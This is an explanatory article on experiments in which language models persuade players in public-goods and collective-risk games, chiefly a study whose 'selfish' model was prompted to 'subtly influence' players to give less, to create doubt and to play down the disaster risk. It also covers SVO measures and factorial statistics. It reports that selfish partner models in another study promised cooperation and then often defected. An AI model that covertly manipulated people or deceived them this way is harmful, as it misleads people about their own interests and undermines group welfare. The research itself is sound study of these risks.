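# Experimental designs for testing language-model persuasion in cooperative social dilemmas

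## What are public-goods and collective-risk games, and what would persuasion change in them?

In a social dilemma, each person gains by holding back, but the group gains if everyone contributes. Cutting carbon emissions is the usual example. Behavioural economists study these dilemmas with small games played for real money, in which the experimenter sets the rewards and records every choice. In a public-goods game, players choose how much to give to a shared pot that benefits everyone, including those who gave nothing. A collective-risk game is a public-goods game in which the group must reach a target total. If it falls short, its members will probably lose the money they kept.

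Researchers have begun to pair players of these games with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to instruct it to persuade them to give more or less. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 1,283 participants in a collective-risk game. Whether a player gains or loses by listening to the model depends on the payoffs, which differ between the two games more than the games' descriptions suggest.

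### The linear public-goods game

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a public-goods game in which four players each start with 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among all four players, regardless of who gave. Each token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four give everything, the 80 tokens become 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each ends with the original 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the free-rider keeps 20 and receives 24 from the pot, for a total of 44, while the three givers end with 24 each.

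*Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* states the general rule. A player who starts with ω tokens and gives x earns

ω − x + β × (everyone's gifts added together),

where β is the return to each player from one token in the pot. Giving nothing is the best choice for the individual whenever β is below 1, because a token kept is worth 1 and a token given returns only β. Giving everything is best for the group whenever β times the number of players exceeds 1. With four players and β = 0.4, both conditions hold.

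A player earns the most here by giving nothing, whatever the others give. A model that urges players to give less is therefore always giving sound financial advice. If it urges them to give more, it is asking for a sacrifice, because each token given costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three players a total of 1.2.

### The collective-risk game

In each of five rounds, Møller and colleagues gave five players 10 tokens each. The threshold, the total the group had to contribute in a round, was 30 tokens, or 6 per player, and it fell by 6 if someone dropped out. When the group reached the threshold, everyone kept the tokens they had not given. When the group fell short, there was an 80% chance that a fictional flood would wipe out everyone's earnings for that round; otherwise, players still kept their remaining tokens. Each token kept was worth five US cents.

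If all five players give 6, each keeps 4 for certain. If all give nothing, each has a one-in-five chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. The group does twice as well by cooperating, but that does not determine what any one player should do. The calculations below are based on the published rules and assume a player who cares only about her own average earnings.

Let S be the total that the other four players give. If S is 30 or more, the player earns most by giving nothing. If S is below 30, her only sensible choices are to give nothing, which leaves her 2 tokens on average, or to give exactly the missing 30 − S, which leaves her S − 20 tokens for certain. A smaller gift spends tokens without bringing the total to 30, and a larger one spends more than the group needs. Giving the missing amount is the better choice when S − 20 is more than 2, that is, when the others give more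 than 22.

| The other four give | Best reply | Player's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 21 | nothing | 2 |
| 22 | nothing, or 8 | 2 either way |
| 23 to 29 | exactly the gap (7 down to 1) | 3 up to 9 |
| 30 or more | nothing | 10 |

A risk-averse player would also fill a gap of 8, and perhaps one of 9, because they may prefer one or two guaranteed tokens to a small chance of ten.

The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium, outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only their own gift. In the first, nobody gives, and no single player could rescue the group with 10 tokens. In the second, the group gives exactly 30 tokens, so every gift is needed, and nobody gives too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proves for a closely related game that no other equilibria exist, and that in the successful kind no player gives more than the risk multiplied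 by the starting sum. In the game of Møller and colleagues, that cap is 0.8 × 10 = 8 tokens. The gifts need not be equal. Gifts of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 are as stable as five gifts of 6, though much less fair.

This means that persuading a player to be selfish isn't always the same as persuading her to give less. Suppose the others give 24 and she has pledged 6. If she cuts her contribution to 5, she saves one token but the group misses its target, and her average earnings fall from 4 to 1. Giving nothing would earn her 2 on average, still half of what she had. If the others give 26, she can cut her contribution from 6 to 4 and the group still succeeds, so she earns 6 instead of 4. "Give less" is therefore good advice only in the second case, even for a purely selfish player. "Give more" can also be bad advice. With the others at 24, raising her contribution from 6 to 8 costs her 2 tokens and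 helps only if the others give less than she expected.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the game as a small model of climate policy. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Six people each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, gave €0, €2 or €4 toward a group target of €120. If they missed the target, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. An equal share of the target was €20, which left each player €20 to keep. A player who gave nothing in a failing group would keep, on average, €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it. A strong common interest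 in succeeding was evidently not enough, which is consistent with the main difficulty being trusting others to do their share.

Milinski and colleagues set one target for the whole game and held one lottery at the end, so a group that started badly could catch up. Møller and colleagues set a new target and held a new lottery in each round. In their design, a bad first round puts only that round's earnings at risk. The next round starts from the same 10 tokens, and the last result can influence it only through players' memory.

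The coordination problem also depends on players knowing where the threshold lies. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that a known threshold turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which players mainly need to settle on the same outcome. It also reports that when the threshold is uncertain, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma again and cooperation collapses. In a prisoners' dilemma, as in the linear game, holding back is best for each player whatever the others do. Møller and colleagues told their players the threshold.

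### What a persuader could change

Suppose a player pledges 6 tokens, talks to a language model, and then gives 4. The conversation may have changed how much she cares about the others, what she expects them to do, how she understands the rules, or what behaviour she thinks the group accepts. An experimenter can't tell from the two numbers alone why she gave less than she pledged.

How much a change in a player's preferences matters depends on the game. If the other four players give 20 tokens, the group is saved only if she gives all 10 of hers. A purely selfish player would give nothing and expect to earn 2. But giving everything would raise the others' combined expected earnings from 4 to 20, so she should do it if she values a token in their hands at more than one eighth of a token in her own. In the four-player linear game, the same calculation gives one half. A slight appeal to concern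 for others could therefore change her decision when the group is near the threshold, but not in a linear game.

Persuasion can also change what a player expects others to give. In the linear game, this can affect how much a conditional cooperator gives, since she gives more when others do, but not a purely selfish player, whose best choice is the same whatever she expects. *The determinants of trust* describes measuring conditional cooperation by asking participants how much they would give for each possible average gift by the others, then taking the slope of their answers. If a player's slope is 0.5 and a model persuades her to expect an average gift of 4 tokens instead of 8, she will give 2 fewer, even though her attitude to cooperation has not changed.

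In the collective-risk game, beliefs about what others will give affect even a selfish player's best choice, because players decide without knowing the others' contributions in that round. Suppose a selfish player thinks the others will give either 24 tokens or too few for her gift to help. Giving 6 tokens leaves her with 4 in the good case and an average of 0.8 in the bad one, while giving nothing leaves her with an average of 2 in both. She therefore does better on average by giving if the chance of the good case is above 37.5%. A model that lowered her estimate of that chance from 50% to 30% would make giving nothing her best choice, without appealing to her values. Møller and colleagues included this method in one version of their selfish model, whose instructions for dealing with cooperative players include creating doubt about what others will contribute.

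A persuader can also correct or distort a player's understanding of the rules. Giving the equal share of 6 tokens is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is at least 60%, because below that a player expects to keep more than 4 tokens by giving nothing. The true risk was 80%, but a player who left a conversation thinking it was nearer 50% would see no reason to give her share, even if the group needed it. Møller and colleagues supplied the selfish model with arguments that included "80% is just a probability, maximize expected value". Taken literally, this is sound advice, and a player would follow it by filling the gap when the others give between 23 and 29 tokens. If she took it as a reason to give little, she would have been misled about her own interest rather than persuaded to be selfish.

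Norms are harder to measure, because what people expect others to do is easily confused with what they believe others think one should do. Møller and colleagues cite work by Szekely and colleagues that separates the two and found that both predict contributions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, found that participants' view of the norm was the strongest predictor of cooperation. But they measured this view by paying participants to guess how often other participants cooperated, which captures a belief about behaviour as much as a norm. They also collected the guesses after the game, so participants' own choices may have influenced their answers.

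Which of these routes works also varies from person to person. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a collective-risk experiment in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. It reports that this communication helped prosocial players keep contributing as the group fell behind, but did not sway genuine free-riders. Those messages came from fellow players with money at stake, and it is an open question whether a language model's messages would also affect some types of player and not others. This is one reason experimenters measure each player's disposition before the game starts.

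### Social value orientation

The usual measure is Social Value Orientation (SVO). *Wherefore art thou competitors* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a preference for certain ways of dividing outcomes between oneself and others. A cooperative (or "prosocial") person wants a high joint total and a small difference between the two outcomes. An individualistic person wants the most for herself and is indifferent to what the other person gets. A competitive person wants to get as much more than the other person as possible.

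The three types of player have different interests in a collective-risk game. A cooperative player may have reason to give more than 8 tokens to save the group, as in the example with a gap of 10. An individualistic player chooses the best reply from the table. A competitive player always has a motive to give less than the others, because Huynh and colleagues show that a player who gives less than another in the same game has higher expected earnings than that player, whether the group succeeds or fails.

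One common test, the Triple Dominance Measure, consists of nine choices between three ways of dividing points. In the first, the options are 480 for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. The equal split counts as cooperative and the second option as individualistic. The third counts as competitive because it earns the chooser no more than the equal split, and its only attraction is a 400-point lead over the other person. Researchers classify people who give the same kind of answer at least six times out of nine and leave everyone else unclassified.

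The other widely used test is the Slider Measure of Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. People choose a point along each of six scales of possible divisions, and the researchers convert the average amounts for self and other into an angle:

angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)].

A larger angle means more weight on the other person. Angles above 22.45° count as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and lower ones as competitive. Murphy and colleagues classify the few angles above 57.15° separately as altruistic. They recommend using the angle itself because dividing it into classes loses information.

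Møller and colleagues cite Murphy and colleagues' paper on the Slider Measure for their test, but the nine items they print match those of the *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation* one for one, and they apply its six-of-nine rule. Liu and colleagues compared the two tests in 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. The Triple Dominance Measure left 16.8% unclassified. Of the rest, it classed 53.9% as prosocial, 32.4% as individualistic and 13.7% as competitive. The Slider Measure classed only 2.7% of the full sample as competitive. The two tests put a person in the same class 69.6% of the time. They disagree partly because only two of the Slider's six items separate competitive from individualistic people.

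Given this, it is odd that Møller and colleagues found no competitive participants. The same nine questions would have identified about 146 of 1,283 people as competitive, calculated from the rate in Liu and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues studied mostly students, while Møller and colleagues recruited adults with a mean age of about 40 through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. This may explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

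People's labels can also change on retesting. When Murphy and colleagues repeated the Triple Dominance Measure after a week, 32 of 46 people (70%) were placed in the same class, compared with 41 of 46 (89%) for the Slider Measure. A person's orientation also only weakly predicts what she will do in a particular game. In a separate study of 100 people, the Slider angle had a correlation of 0.239 with cooperation in a single prisoners' dilemma, which, squared, is about 6% of the variation. A model that tailors its arguments to a player's class therefore relies on a rough and sometimes wrong description of her.

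### Advisers, players and random assignment

Experimenters steer a language model mainly through its system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation and users do not normally see. They can change this prompt to make the same model argue for higher or lower contributions. They can also use it to personalise the arguments, by giving the model information about the participant. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, that information was the player's SVO class.

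The model in that experiment was an adviser that held no tokens and could affect the outcome only by changing a person's mind. In other studies the model is a player. Wang and colleagues had 1,152 people play prisoners' dilemmas, some with each other and some with language models instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The partners exchanged messages before each chose. People who were told they faced a machine cooperated with the fair models about as often as with other people, and less often with the cooperative and selfish ones. A participant's earnings in such a game depend on the model's move as well as her own, so a person who refuses to cooperate with a selfish model may have found its message unconvincing, or may have found it pleasant but expected the model to cheat. The selfish models nearly always wrote that they would cooperate, and then frequently did not.

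Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play a collective-risk game with no human players. Four of the five kept contributing even when the risk of disaster was zero and contributing could gain them nothing. This result is evidence of how models spend their own tokens, but not of how well they would persuade a person to contribute hers.

Random assignment allows these experiments to establish cause and effect. Researchers cannot observe the same player making the same decision both with and without the conversation, so they assign participants to conditions, or arms, at random. People in different arms are then similar on average in age, generosity, patience and other traits, including those nobody measured. A difference in contributions that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the condition. Møller and colleagues assigned whole groups, so all five players in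 a game received the same treatment.

Experimenters cannot randomly assign players' social value orientation. They can still make a randomised comparison among cooperative players, between those with and without a persuasive model. But because the comparison between cooperative and individualistic players is not randomised, if the model influences one type more than the other, the cause may be their orientation or any other difference between them.

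## How did one experiment cross personalisation with persuasion direction, and what did it find?

Møller and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to several earlier studies in which AI assistants had given players information or strategic advice about a cooperation game. This had increased cooperation little or not at all. The researchers suspected that information was the wrong thing to supply, so they built an assistant to persuade players instead.

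The experiment varied the direction of the assistant's persuasion and whether it was personalised. The model had instructions to raise contributions in half of the AI games and to lower them in the other half. Within each half, the model received the player's SVO class and a matching list of arguments in some games but not in others. This two-by-two factorial design had four AI arms. Two more arms had no AI. In one, the control, players received no persuasion, and in the other they read a fixed message.

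### A participant's session

Participants joined through Prolific and received $3 plus a bonus of up to $2.50. After agreeing to take part, they gave their age, gender and education, and rated four statements about trust and cooperation on a five-point scale, such as "I usually trust others when making decisions in group settings".

Participants then took the nine-item SVO test. The original, *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, uses points and asks people to imagine that each point has value. Møller's team instead showed dollar amounts, such as $480 for each person, but told participants that the test would not affect their earnings, so a generous answer cost them nothing.

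Participants read the rules of the game only after the test, then played five rounds in groups of five. Players could not talk to each other, and after each round they learned the group's total but not how much each player had given.

In the control arm, players made one decision per round and had 30 seconds to make it. In the other five arms, players first pledged a number of tokens, then read a message or had a written chat of at least 30 seconds with the model, and finally confirmed or changed their pledge. Only the final choice counted toward the threshold, but the researchers recorded both numbers so they could measure how much each player's choice changed within a round. They have no such measure for control players, who chose only once per round.

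After the last round, participants described their strategy and said whether the risk of disaster had influenced them, whether the others had behaved fairly and whether their trust in the others had changed. Those in the AI arms also rated how the AI had influenced their contributions, from "much more" to "much less". Everyone then rated the four opening statements again. The paper charts the answers about the AI's influence but doesn't analyse the repeated ratings, which could have shown whether the selfish model left people less trusting in general.

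### The six arms

The researchers assigned whole groups to the six arms, and the table gives the size of each arm. "Generic" means an AI arm without the SVO information.

| Arm | Games | Players | Between the pledge and the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | 241 | No second step |
| Static message | 51 | 207 | A short text in favour of high contributions |
| Cooperative AI, generic | 50 | 217 | A chat with a model that argues for giving more |
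| Cooperative AI, personalised | 52 | 199 | The same, with the player's SVO class and matching arguments |
| Selfish AI, generic | 50 | 206 | A chat with a model that argues for giving less |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 52 | 213 | The same, with the player's SVO class and matching arguments |

The 1,283 players, 50.7% of them men, were those left after the researchers removed inactive participants and low-quality responses. The researchers also discarded any game that fell below three players.

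The control arm had the smallest share of these losses. If every room began with five people, the published counts imply that the final sample includes 241 of the 260 people in the control games (93%) and 1,042 of the 1,275 in the other five arms combined (82%). The static-message arm lost about as large a share as the chat arms, so the AI probably did not cause the difference, but longer and more repetitive rounds might have. The paper does not report how many people left and how many the researchers removed. In either case, the players who remained in the control arm may differ somewhat from those who remained in the other arms, and random assignment cannot correct for this because it took place before these losses.

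The static message proposed a solution to a problem, which researchers on social movements call prognostic framing. It had five versions, which each group saw in random order over the five rounds. All five recommended high contributions, and several went beyond the equal share of 6 tokens. One advised "creating a contribution surplus relative to the minimum required", which makes sense only as a cushion in case other players give too little.

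The researchers had also considered personalising the static messages. In pilot experiments they tried messages that identified the problem, proposed a solution, called for action, or appealed to expertise or institutional authority. All of them performed about equally well, but those proposing a solution did slightly better, and the researchers kept only that type to save money. As a result, only the AI arms cross personalisation with persuasion direction, and the experiment has no static message that is personalised or that argues for giving less.

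### What the prompts contained

The paper prints the prompts, which begin with a long background section listing the rules, the current round, the number of players, the threshold and the equal share. This section also includes the player's first pledge for the round, her final choices in earlier rounds with their average, and the full record of her previous conversations with the model. In round four, for example, the model could refer to something the player had written in round one.

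One passage in the background mistakenly describes disaster as certain if the group misses the threshold, while another describes it as probabilistic. A model that repeated the first description to the player would have overstated the risk. The paper does not report whether this happened.

After the background, each prompt set out the model's task. In the cooperative version, the task was to "subtly influence" the participant to contribute more, both in the current round and in later ones. The selfish version used nearly the same wording for contributing less. Both versions also included instructions to discuss the participant's reasoning naturally and not to point out explicitly that she could still change her mind.

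The cooperative prompt listed four objectives. The selfish prompt reversed those four and added two more: to present a low contribution as smart and financially optimal, and to play down the risk of disaster. The added objectives do not depend on the player's SVO class, so the generic selfish model had some suggested arguments, while the generic cooperative model had almost none beyond the rules of the game.

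In the personalised arms, the prompt also named the player's SVO class and gave the model a persuasion strategy for it.

| Player's SVO class | Strategy for raising contributions | Strategy for lowering contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Duty to the team, fairness, leadership, and some guilt about letting others down | Cooperation is naive, and others will exploit her generosity |
| Individualistic | A contribution is insurance for her own earnings | Each token given is money lost, and disaster is only a probability |
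| Competitive | A high contribution shows strength and status | Let others carry the burden and finish ahead of them |
| Unclassified | Try several kinds of argument and adapt to her replies | The same, with a focus on personal earnings |

The generic model also received each player's pledge and history and could respond to what the player wrote, so its messages differed from person to person too. Partly for this reason, Møller and colleagues call the fuller version "semi-personalized". They describe the generic prompt as the same text without the SVO portion, but they do not print it separately. One of the four shared objectives is to apply "SVO-specific persuasion", and it is unclear whether they removed that line too.

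The experiment never used the competitive strategies because the test classed nobody as competitive. If the scoring missed competitive participants, those in the personalised arms received arguments meant for other players, most likely those from the mixed strategy for unclassified players.

That mixed strategy may have been fairly common in any case. The paper gives no count of unclassified players, but at the 16.8% rate that Liu and colleagues found, about 69 of the 412 players in the two personalised arms would have met a model that had no useful information about their orientation. *Instruments*, a guide to personality measures for researchers on social dilemmas, mentions that this number can be reduced by putting anyone with six individualistic or competitive answers into a single "proself" class.

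### Results over all five rounds

The next table gives the published averages. The threshold column shows how many of the five rounds a group won on average, and the bonus is for the whole game.

| Arm | Average contribution per round (tokens) | Thresholds met per game (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Static message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, generic | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
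| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, generic | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The static message made almost no difference over the whole game. Both cooperative models did somewhat better than the control, and both selfish models did much worse.

Contributions changed much less than group success did, so contributions alone understate the harm done by the selfish model. Players with the personalised selfish model gave 14% less than control players, but their groups met 46% fewer thresholds. The game required 6 tokens per player and control groups gave only 6.30, so a small reduction by each player was often enough to make the group miss the threshold.

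Under the payment rule, each player would earn a bonus of $1.00 over the game if everyone gave exactly 6 tokens in every round, and $0.50 on average if nobody gave anything. Players with the personalised selfish model gave away more than half of their tokens but earned $0.49, about what they would have earned if the whole group had given nothing.

The selfish prompt's stated goal was to maximise the player's personal earnings, and the advice failed to do this. But everyone in the room received it at once. A single player who gave less while four others gave as much as before might have earned more.

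Over the five rounds, the personalised cooperative model did slightly worse than the generic one on all three measures, by 0.05 tokens, 0.09 thresholds and one cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The table has no confidence intervals, and the tests the paper describes compare each arm with the control, not with the other arms.

There is also reason to be careful about which of the two was ahead, because their published averages don't fit their reported numbers of games. Every game had five rounds, so the total number of thresholds met in an arm must be a whole number. In 50 generic games, 214 successes would average 4.28 and 215 would average 4.30, so the published 4.29 is impossible. The 52 personalised games can't average the published 4.20 either. Both averages are possible if the numbers of games are swapped, since 223 successes in 52 games average 4.29 and 210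 in 50 games average 4.20. The published averages for the other four arms fit their numbers of games.

This check uses the published figures and assumes a plain average over games. The simplest explanation is that the text lists the two game counts in the wrong order, which would hardly matter. If instead the table has the two cooperative rows in the wrong order, the personalised model was slightly ahead over the whole game. Without the raw data to settle this, the safest reading is that the two cooperative models performed about equally well.

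### The first round and the later ones

The first-round ordering is different and more favourable to personalisation. The personalised cooperative model raised contributions and success rates the most in that round, followed by the generic cooperative model and then the static message. The selfish model had a larger effect than any of these, especially when personalised. The paper plots the values for each round but does not print them, so the sizes of the first-round differences are harder to cite than the whole-game averages.

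The researchers compared contributions with the control using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one arm tend to be higher than those in another. They compared success using Fisher's exact test on the numbers of rounds won and lost. By these tests, the selfish model's effect remained significant throughout the game, but the cooperative effects did not last.

The paper's abstract says the cooperative effects faded after the first few rounds, but the results section says they faded after round 1.

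The averages over the whole game suggest that some effect may have lasted past the first round. Groups with a cooperative model met 0.45 to 0.54 more thresholds per game than control groups. If the whole difference came from the first round, the success rate in that round would have been about 45 to 54 percentage points higher than in the control. Either the first-round increase was that large, or a smaller advantage continued in later rounds without reaching significance. An experiment with about 50 groups per arm could easily miss a modest continuing effect.

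The researchers also compared players' first pledges with their final choices within a round. Every intervention moved players in the intended direction, with contributions rising after the static message or the cooperative model and falling after the selfish one. This is consistent with the fading, because a player who starts with a lower pledge can raise it after a conversation and still give no more than control players do.

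To explore what else predicted behaviour, the researchers fitted regression models, which estimate how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The outcomes were a player's contribution and how much she changed it within the round. The factors included her SVO class, her group's size, how much she interacted with the AI and her experimental arm. Models for later rounds also included her previous contribution and whether her group had met the previous threshold.

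Earlier contributions and results generally influenced later ones. Players who interacted longer with the AI also showed larger effects, most clearly in the first round. However, the researchers did not assign conversation lengths, so people already inclined to listen may have written more.

### Cooperative and individualistic players

When Møller and colleagues separated players by SVO class, the two classes appeared to respond to different treatments. Among cooperative players, only the selfish AI changed average contributions relative to the control. Among individualistic players, the personalised cooperative AI led to significantly higher contributions, and the other treatments had no clear effect.

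The second result is the paper's most encouraging sign that personalisation can help cooperation. It also makes sense given the game's incentives. Filling a gap can benefit the player who does it, so an individualistic player could accept the insurance argument without caring about anyone else.

But the evidence is weak. The paper does not report the size of either class, and it describes the data as sparse and unbalanced between the two. The comparison is with the control, so it does not show that the personalised model did better than the generic one among individualistic players. An effect can also be statistically significant in one class and not the other just because the classes differ in size.

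In the regressions, SVO class itself had only a marginal and very uncertain effect on contributions, which fits the weak link between orientation and behaviour in other studies. A meta-analysis by Balliet, Parks and Joireman, cited in *Instruments*, put the correlation at 0.23 when participants were paid. An experiment needs many players of each class to measure such a weak link well, and even more to test whether a treatment affects the classes differently.

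### What happened in the conversations

The share of players who wrote at least one message to the AI did not fall significantly over the game, and the number of messages stayed fairly stable. A loss of interest in the chat is therefore not an obvious explanation for why the cooperative effects faded.

The cooperative model typically suggested one more token than the player had pledged, while the selfish model suggested two or three fewer. The requests therefore differed in size as well as direction, which complicates any comparison between the two directions.

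Players did not fully follow the selfish model. If five people who had each pledged 6 tokens all contributed two fewer, the group would reach only 20, far below the 30 it needed. Yet average contributions in the selfish arms stayed between 5.4 and 5.6 tokens.

The researchers used another language model to sort players' messages by topic, and they don't report checking its labels against human ones. In most messages, players explained why they had chosen their pledge, or agreed or disagreed with the AI's suggestion. Players resisted more when the AI asked them to give more, and tended to start thinking about strategy when it asked them to give less.

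One player reasoned that the group had reached 31 last time when she gave 8, so "7 may still work and leave us at 30". The others had given 23, so 7 was the best reply if she expected them to repeat their contributions. But the plan was risky because the same model was advising everyone else to cut back. If one other player had also given one token less, the group would have missed the threshold by a token.

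### The researchers' conclusions and limitations

Møller and colleagues conclude that persuasive framing can increase cooperation where assistants that supplied information or strategic advice had made little difference, but the increase does not last. They are more worried by the results of persuading people to act selfishly. They argue that if selfish behaviour is easier to entrench than cooperation, hostile actors or badly aligned systems could use persuasive AI to undermine collective action.

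The experiment strongly supports the claim that the selfish arms harmed groups, since the harm is large and appears in every measure in the table. Support for the comparison with informative assistants is weaker, because it rests on other studies with other games. None of the six arms had an AI that explained the game without trying to persuade. The averages for the whole game also don't support the emphasis on personalised framing, because the generic cooperative model did just as well as the personalised one.

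The paper names four limitations:

- It tested only one type of game.
- Group size and the number of rounds were both fixed at five, so larger groups or longer games might develop differently.
- The interventions came in every round, which may have tired participants. The experiment also could not test a message that arrives only when a group needs it most.
- The personalisation relied on rough classes from a single psychological measure.

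The June 2026 version links to an anonymised code repository but does not name the language model, which makes the result hard to compare with later ones because models differ in how well they persuade. The paper also mentions no preregistration (a public plan filed before data collection), so readers cannot tell whether the researchers planned the comparison between SVO classes or chose it after seeing the results.

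The paper also doesn't report what participants knew about the AI's goal. They may have trusted its advice more if they thought it was neutral than if they knew it had been instructed to change their minds. The selfish model in particular might have had smaller effects if participants had known its goal.

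## What do main effects and interactions measure in a two-by-two design?

The four AI arms in Møller and colleagues' experiment combine two directions of persuasion with two levels of personalisation. A reader can correctly calculate from the four average contributions that personalisation lowered contributions by 0.13 tokens, or that it made persuasion 0.08 tokens stronger. Both figures are main effects, but they measure different things, and the experiment was probably too small to establish either effect. Møller and colleagues report neither figure, so the effects below are calculated from their published averages.

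### The formulas

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, traces the standard definitions to the statistician Frank Yates, who built on the work of Ronald Fisher. Yates started from what is now usually called a simple effect, the effect of one factor at one level of the other. A two-by-two design has four simple effects, shown in the margins of this table.

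| Average contribution (tokens) | Generic | Personalised | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative model | 6.62 | 6.57 | −0.05 |
| Selfish model | 5.62 | 5.41 | −0.21 |
| Effect of direction (cooperative minus selfish) | 1.00 | 1.16 | |

A main effect is the average of a factor's two simple effects:

main effect of personalisation = ½ × [(6.57 − 6.62) + (5.41 − 5.62)] = −0.13

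main effect of direction = ½ × [(6.62 − 5.62) + (6.57 − 5.41)] = 1.08

The interaction is the difference between a factor's two simple effects:

interaction = (6.57 − 6.62) − (5.41 − 5.62) = 0.16

The interaction is the same if we start from direction instead of personalisation, since 1.16 − 1.00 is also 0.16. Zhao and Ding (2021) extend the definition to any number of factors in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*. With three factors, the three-way interaction is the difference between two two-way interactions, and the order of the factors again makes no difference.

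Each simple effect equals the main effect plus or minus half the interaction. For direction, 1.08 ± 0.08 gives 1.16 and 1.00. The interaction is small compared with the main effect, so the main effect is a fair summary of both simple effects. It is a poor summary for personalisation, where −0.13 ± 0.08 gives −0.05 and −0.21, the second about four times the size of the first.

### Measuring movement in the intended direction

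A main effect of −0.13 on contributions does not show that personalisation made the models less persuasive, because half of them were instructed to lower contributions. If personalisation had made both models much more persuasive, contributions might have risen by 0.5 tokens with the cooperative model and fallen by 0.5 with the selfish one. The main effect would then be zero, and the whole improvement would appear in the interaction, which would be 1.0.

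An analyst can measure persuasiveness directly by recoding the outcome as how far the average contribution moved from the control average of 6.30 in the intended direction. For the cooperative model, this is the average contribution minus 6.30. For the selfish model, it is 6.30 minus the average contribution.

| Movement in the intended direction (tokens) | Generic | Personalised | Effect of personalisation |
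|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative model | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Selfish model | 0.68 | 0.89 | +0.21 |

Personalisation now has a main effect of ½ × (−0.05 + 0.21) = 0.08. The interaction, taken as selfish minus cooperative, is 0.21 − (−0.05) = 0.26.

The recoding changed only the sign of the selfish model's simple effect. Let c be personalisation's effect on contributions with the cooperative model, and d its effect with the selfish one. In raw tokens, the main effect is (c + d)/2 and the interaction is c − d. Reversing the sign of d changes the main effect to (c − d)/2, half the old interaction, and the interaction to c + d, twice the old main effect.

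| Question | In raw tokens | In the intended direction |
|---|---|---|
| Did personalisation change how much people gave? | Main effect, −0.13 | Interaction, 0.26 |
| Did personalisation make the models more persuasive? | Interaction, 0.16 | Main effect, 0.08 |

People who ask "Does personalisation help?" usually mean the question in the second row. A paper that reports only main effects on raw contributions doesn't answer it. Someone building a purely cooperative assistant needs the simple effect of −0.05, which is the same in both codings, rather than either row.

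An error in the control average would not affect any figure for personalisation, because the control average cancels out of them all. It does not cancel out of the main effect of direction when that effect compares how far each model moved its players from the control. That difference is 0.49 tokens, while the gap between the two models' groups is 1.08 tokens.

The order of the two cooperative averages in the published table is uncertain. Swapping them would change personalisation's effect with the cooperative model from −0.05 to +0.05. Personalisation's main effect on persuasiveness would rise from 0.08 to 0.13, and the interaction would fall from 0.26 to 0.16.

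The size of an interaction also depends on which outcome is measured. Personalisation reduced the number of thresholds met per game by 0.09 with the cooperative model and by 0.50 with the selfish one, an interaction of 0.41 thresholds. Because a group succeeds only if its contributions reach a fixed total, two treatments could have additive effects on contributions and still interact strongly in their effects on group success.

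### How precisely the experiment could measure each effect

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into it. To derive it for these effects, suppose each of the four cells has n games, and the average contribution per game has a standard deviation of s tokens within a cell. The variance of a cell's average is then s²/n. The game is the unit of analysis because players in the same group influence one another.

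A simple effect is the difference between two cell averages, so its variance is 2s²/n. The interaction is the difference between the two simple effects, so its variance is 4s²/n. The main effect is the average of the two simple effects. Their sum also has variance 4s²/n, and halving it divides the variance by four, to s²/n. The standard errors are the square roots of these variances.

Møller and colleagues had 50 to 52 games in each cell but did not publish the standard deviation between games. The next table uses n = 51 and assumes that s is 1.5 tokens. Its last column shows the true effect that an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of finding statistically significant (80% power). That effect is 2.8 standard errors, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

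| Effect | Standard error | With n = 51 and s = 1.5 | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | s/√n | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Simple effect | s√(2/n) | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Interaction | 2s/√n | 0.42 | 1.18 |

On these assumptions, the main effect of direction (1.08) is about five standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of personalisation is only 0.6 standard errors from zero for contributions and 0.4 for persuasiveness. The 0.4 is the same whether one divides the recoded main effect of 0.08 by its standard error of 0.21 or the raw interaction of 0.16 by its standard error of 0.42. Recoding an interaction as a main effect adds no information, so it can't increase power.

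A rough 95% confidence interval for personalisation's effect on persuasiveness runs from −0.33 to 0.49 tokens. The upper end is larger than the generic cooperative model's entire effect relative to the control, and the lower end would cancel that effect. The experiment therefore can't establish whether personalisation makes the model much more persuasive, makes it less persuasive or has no effect.

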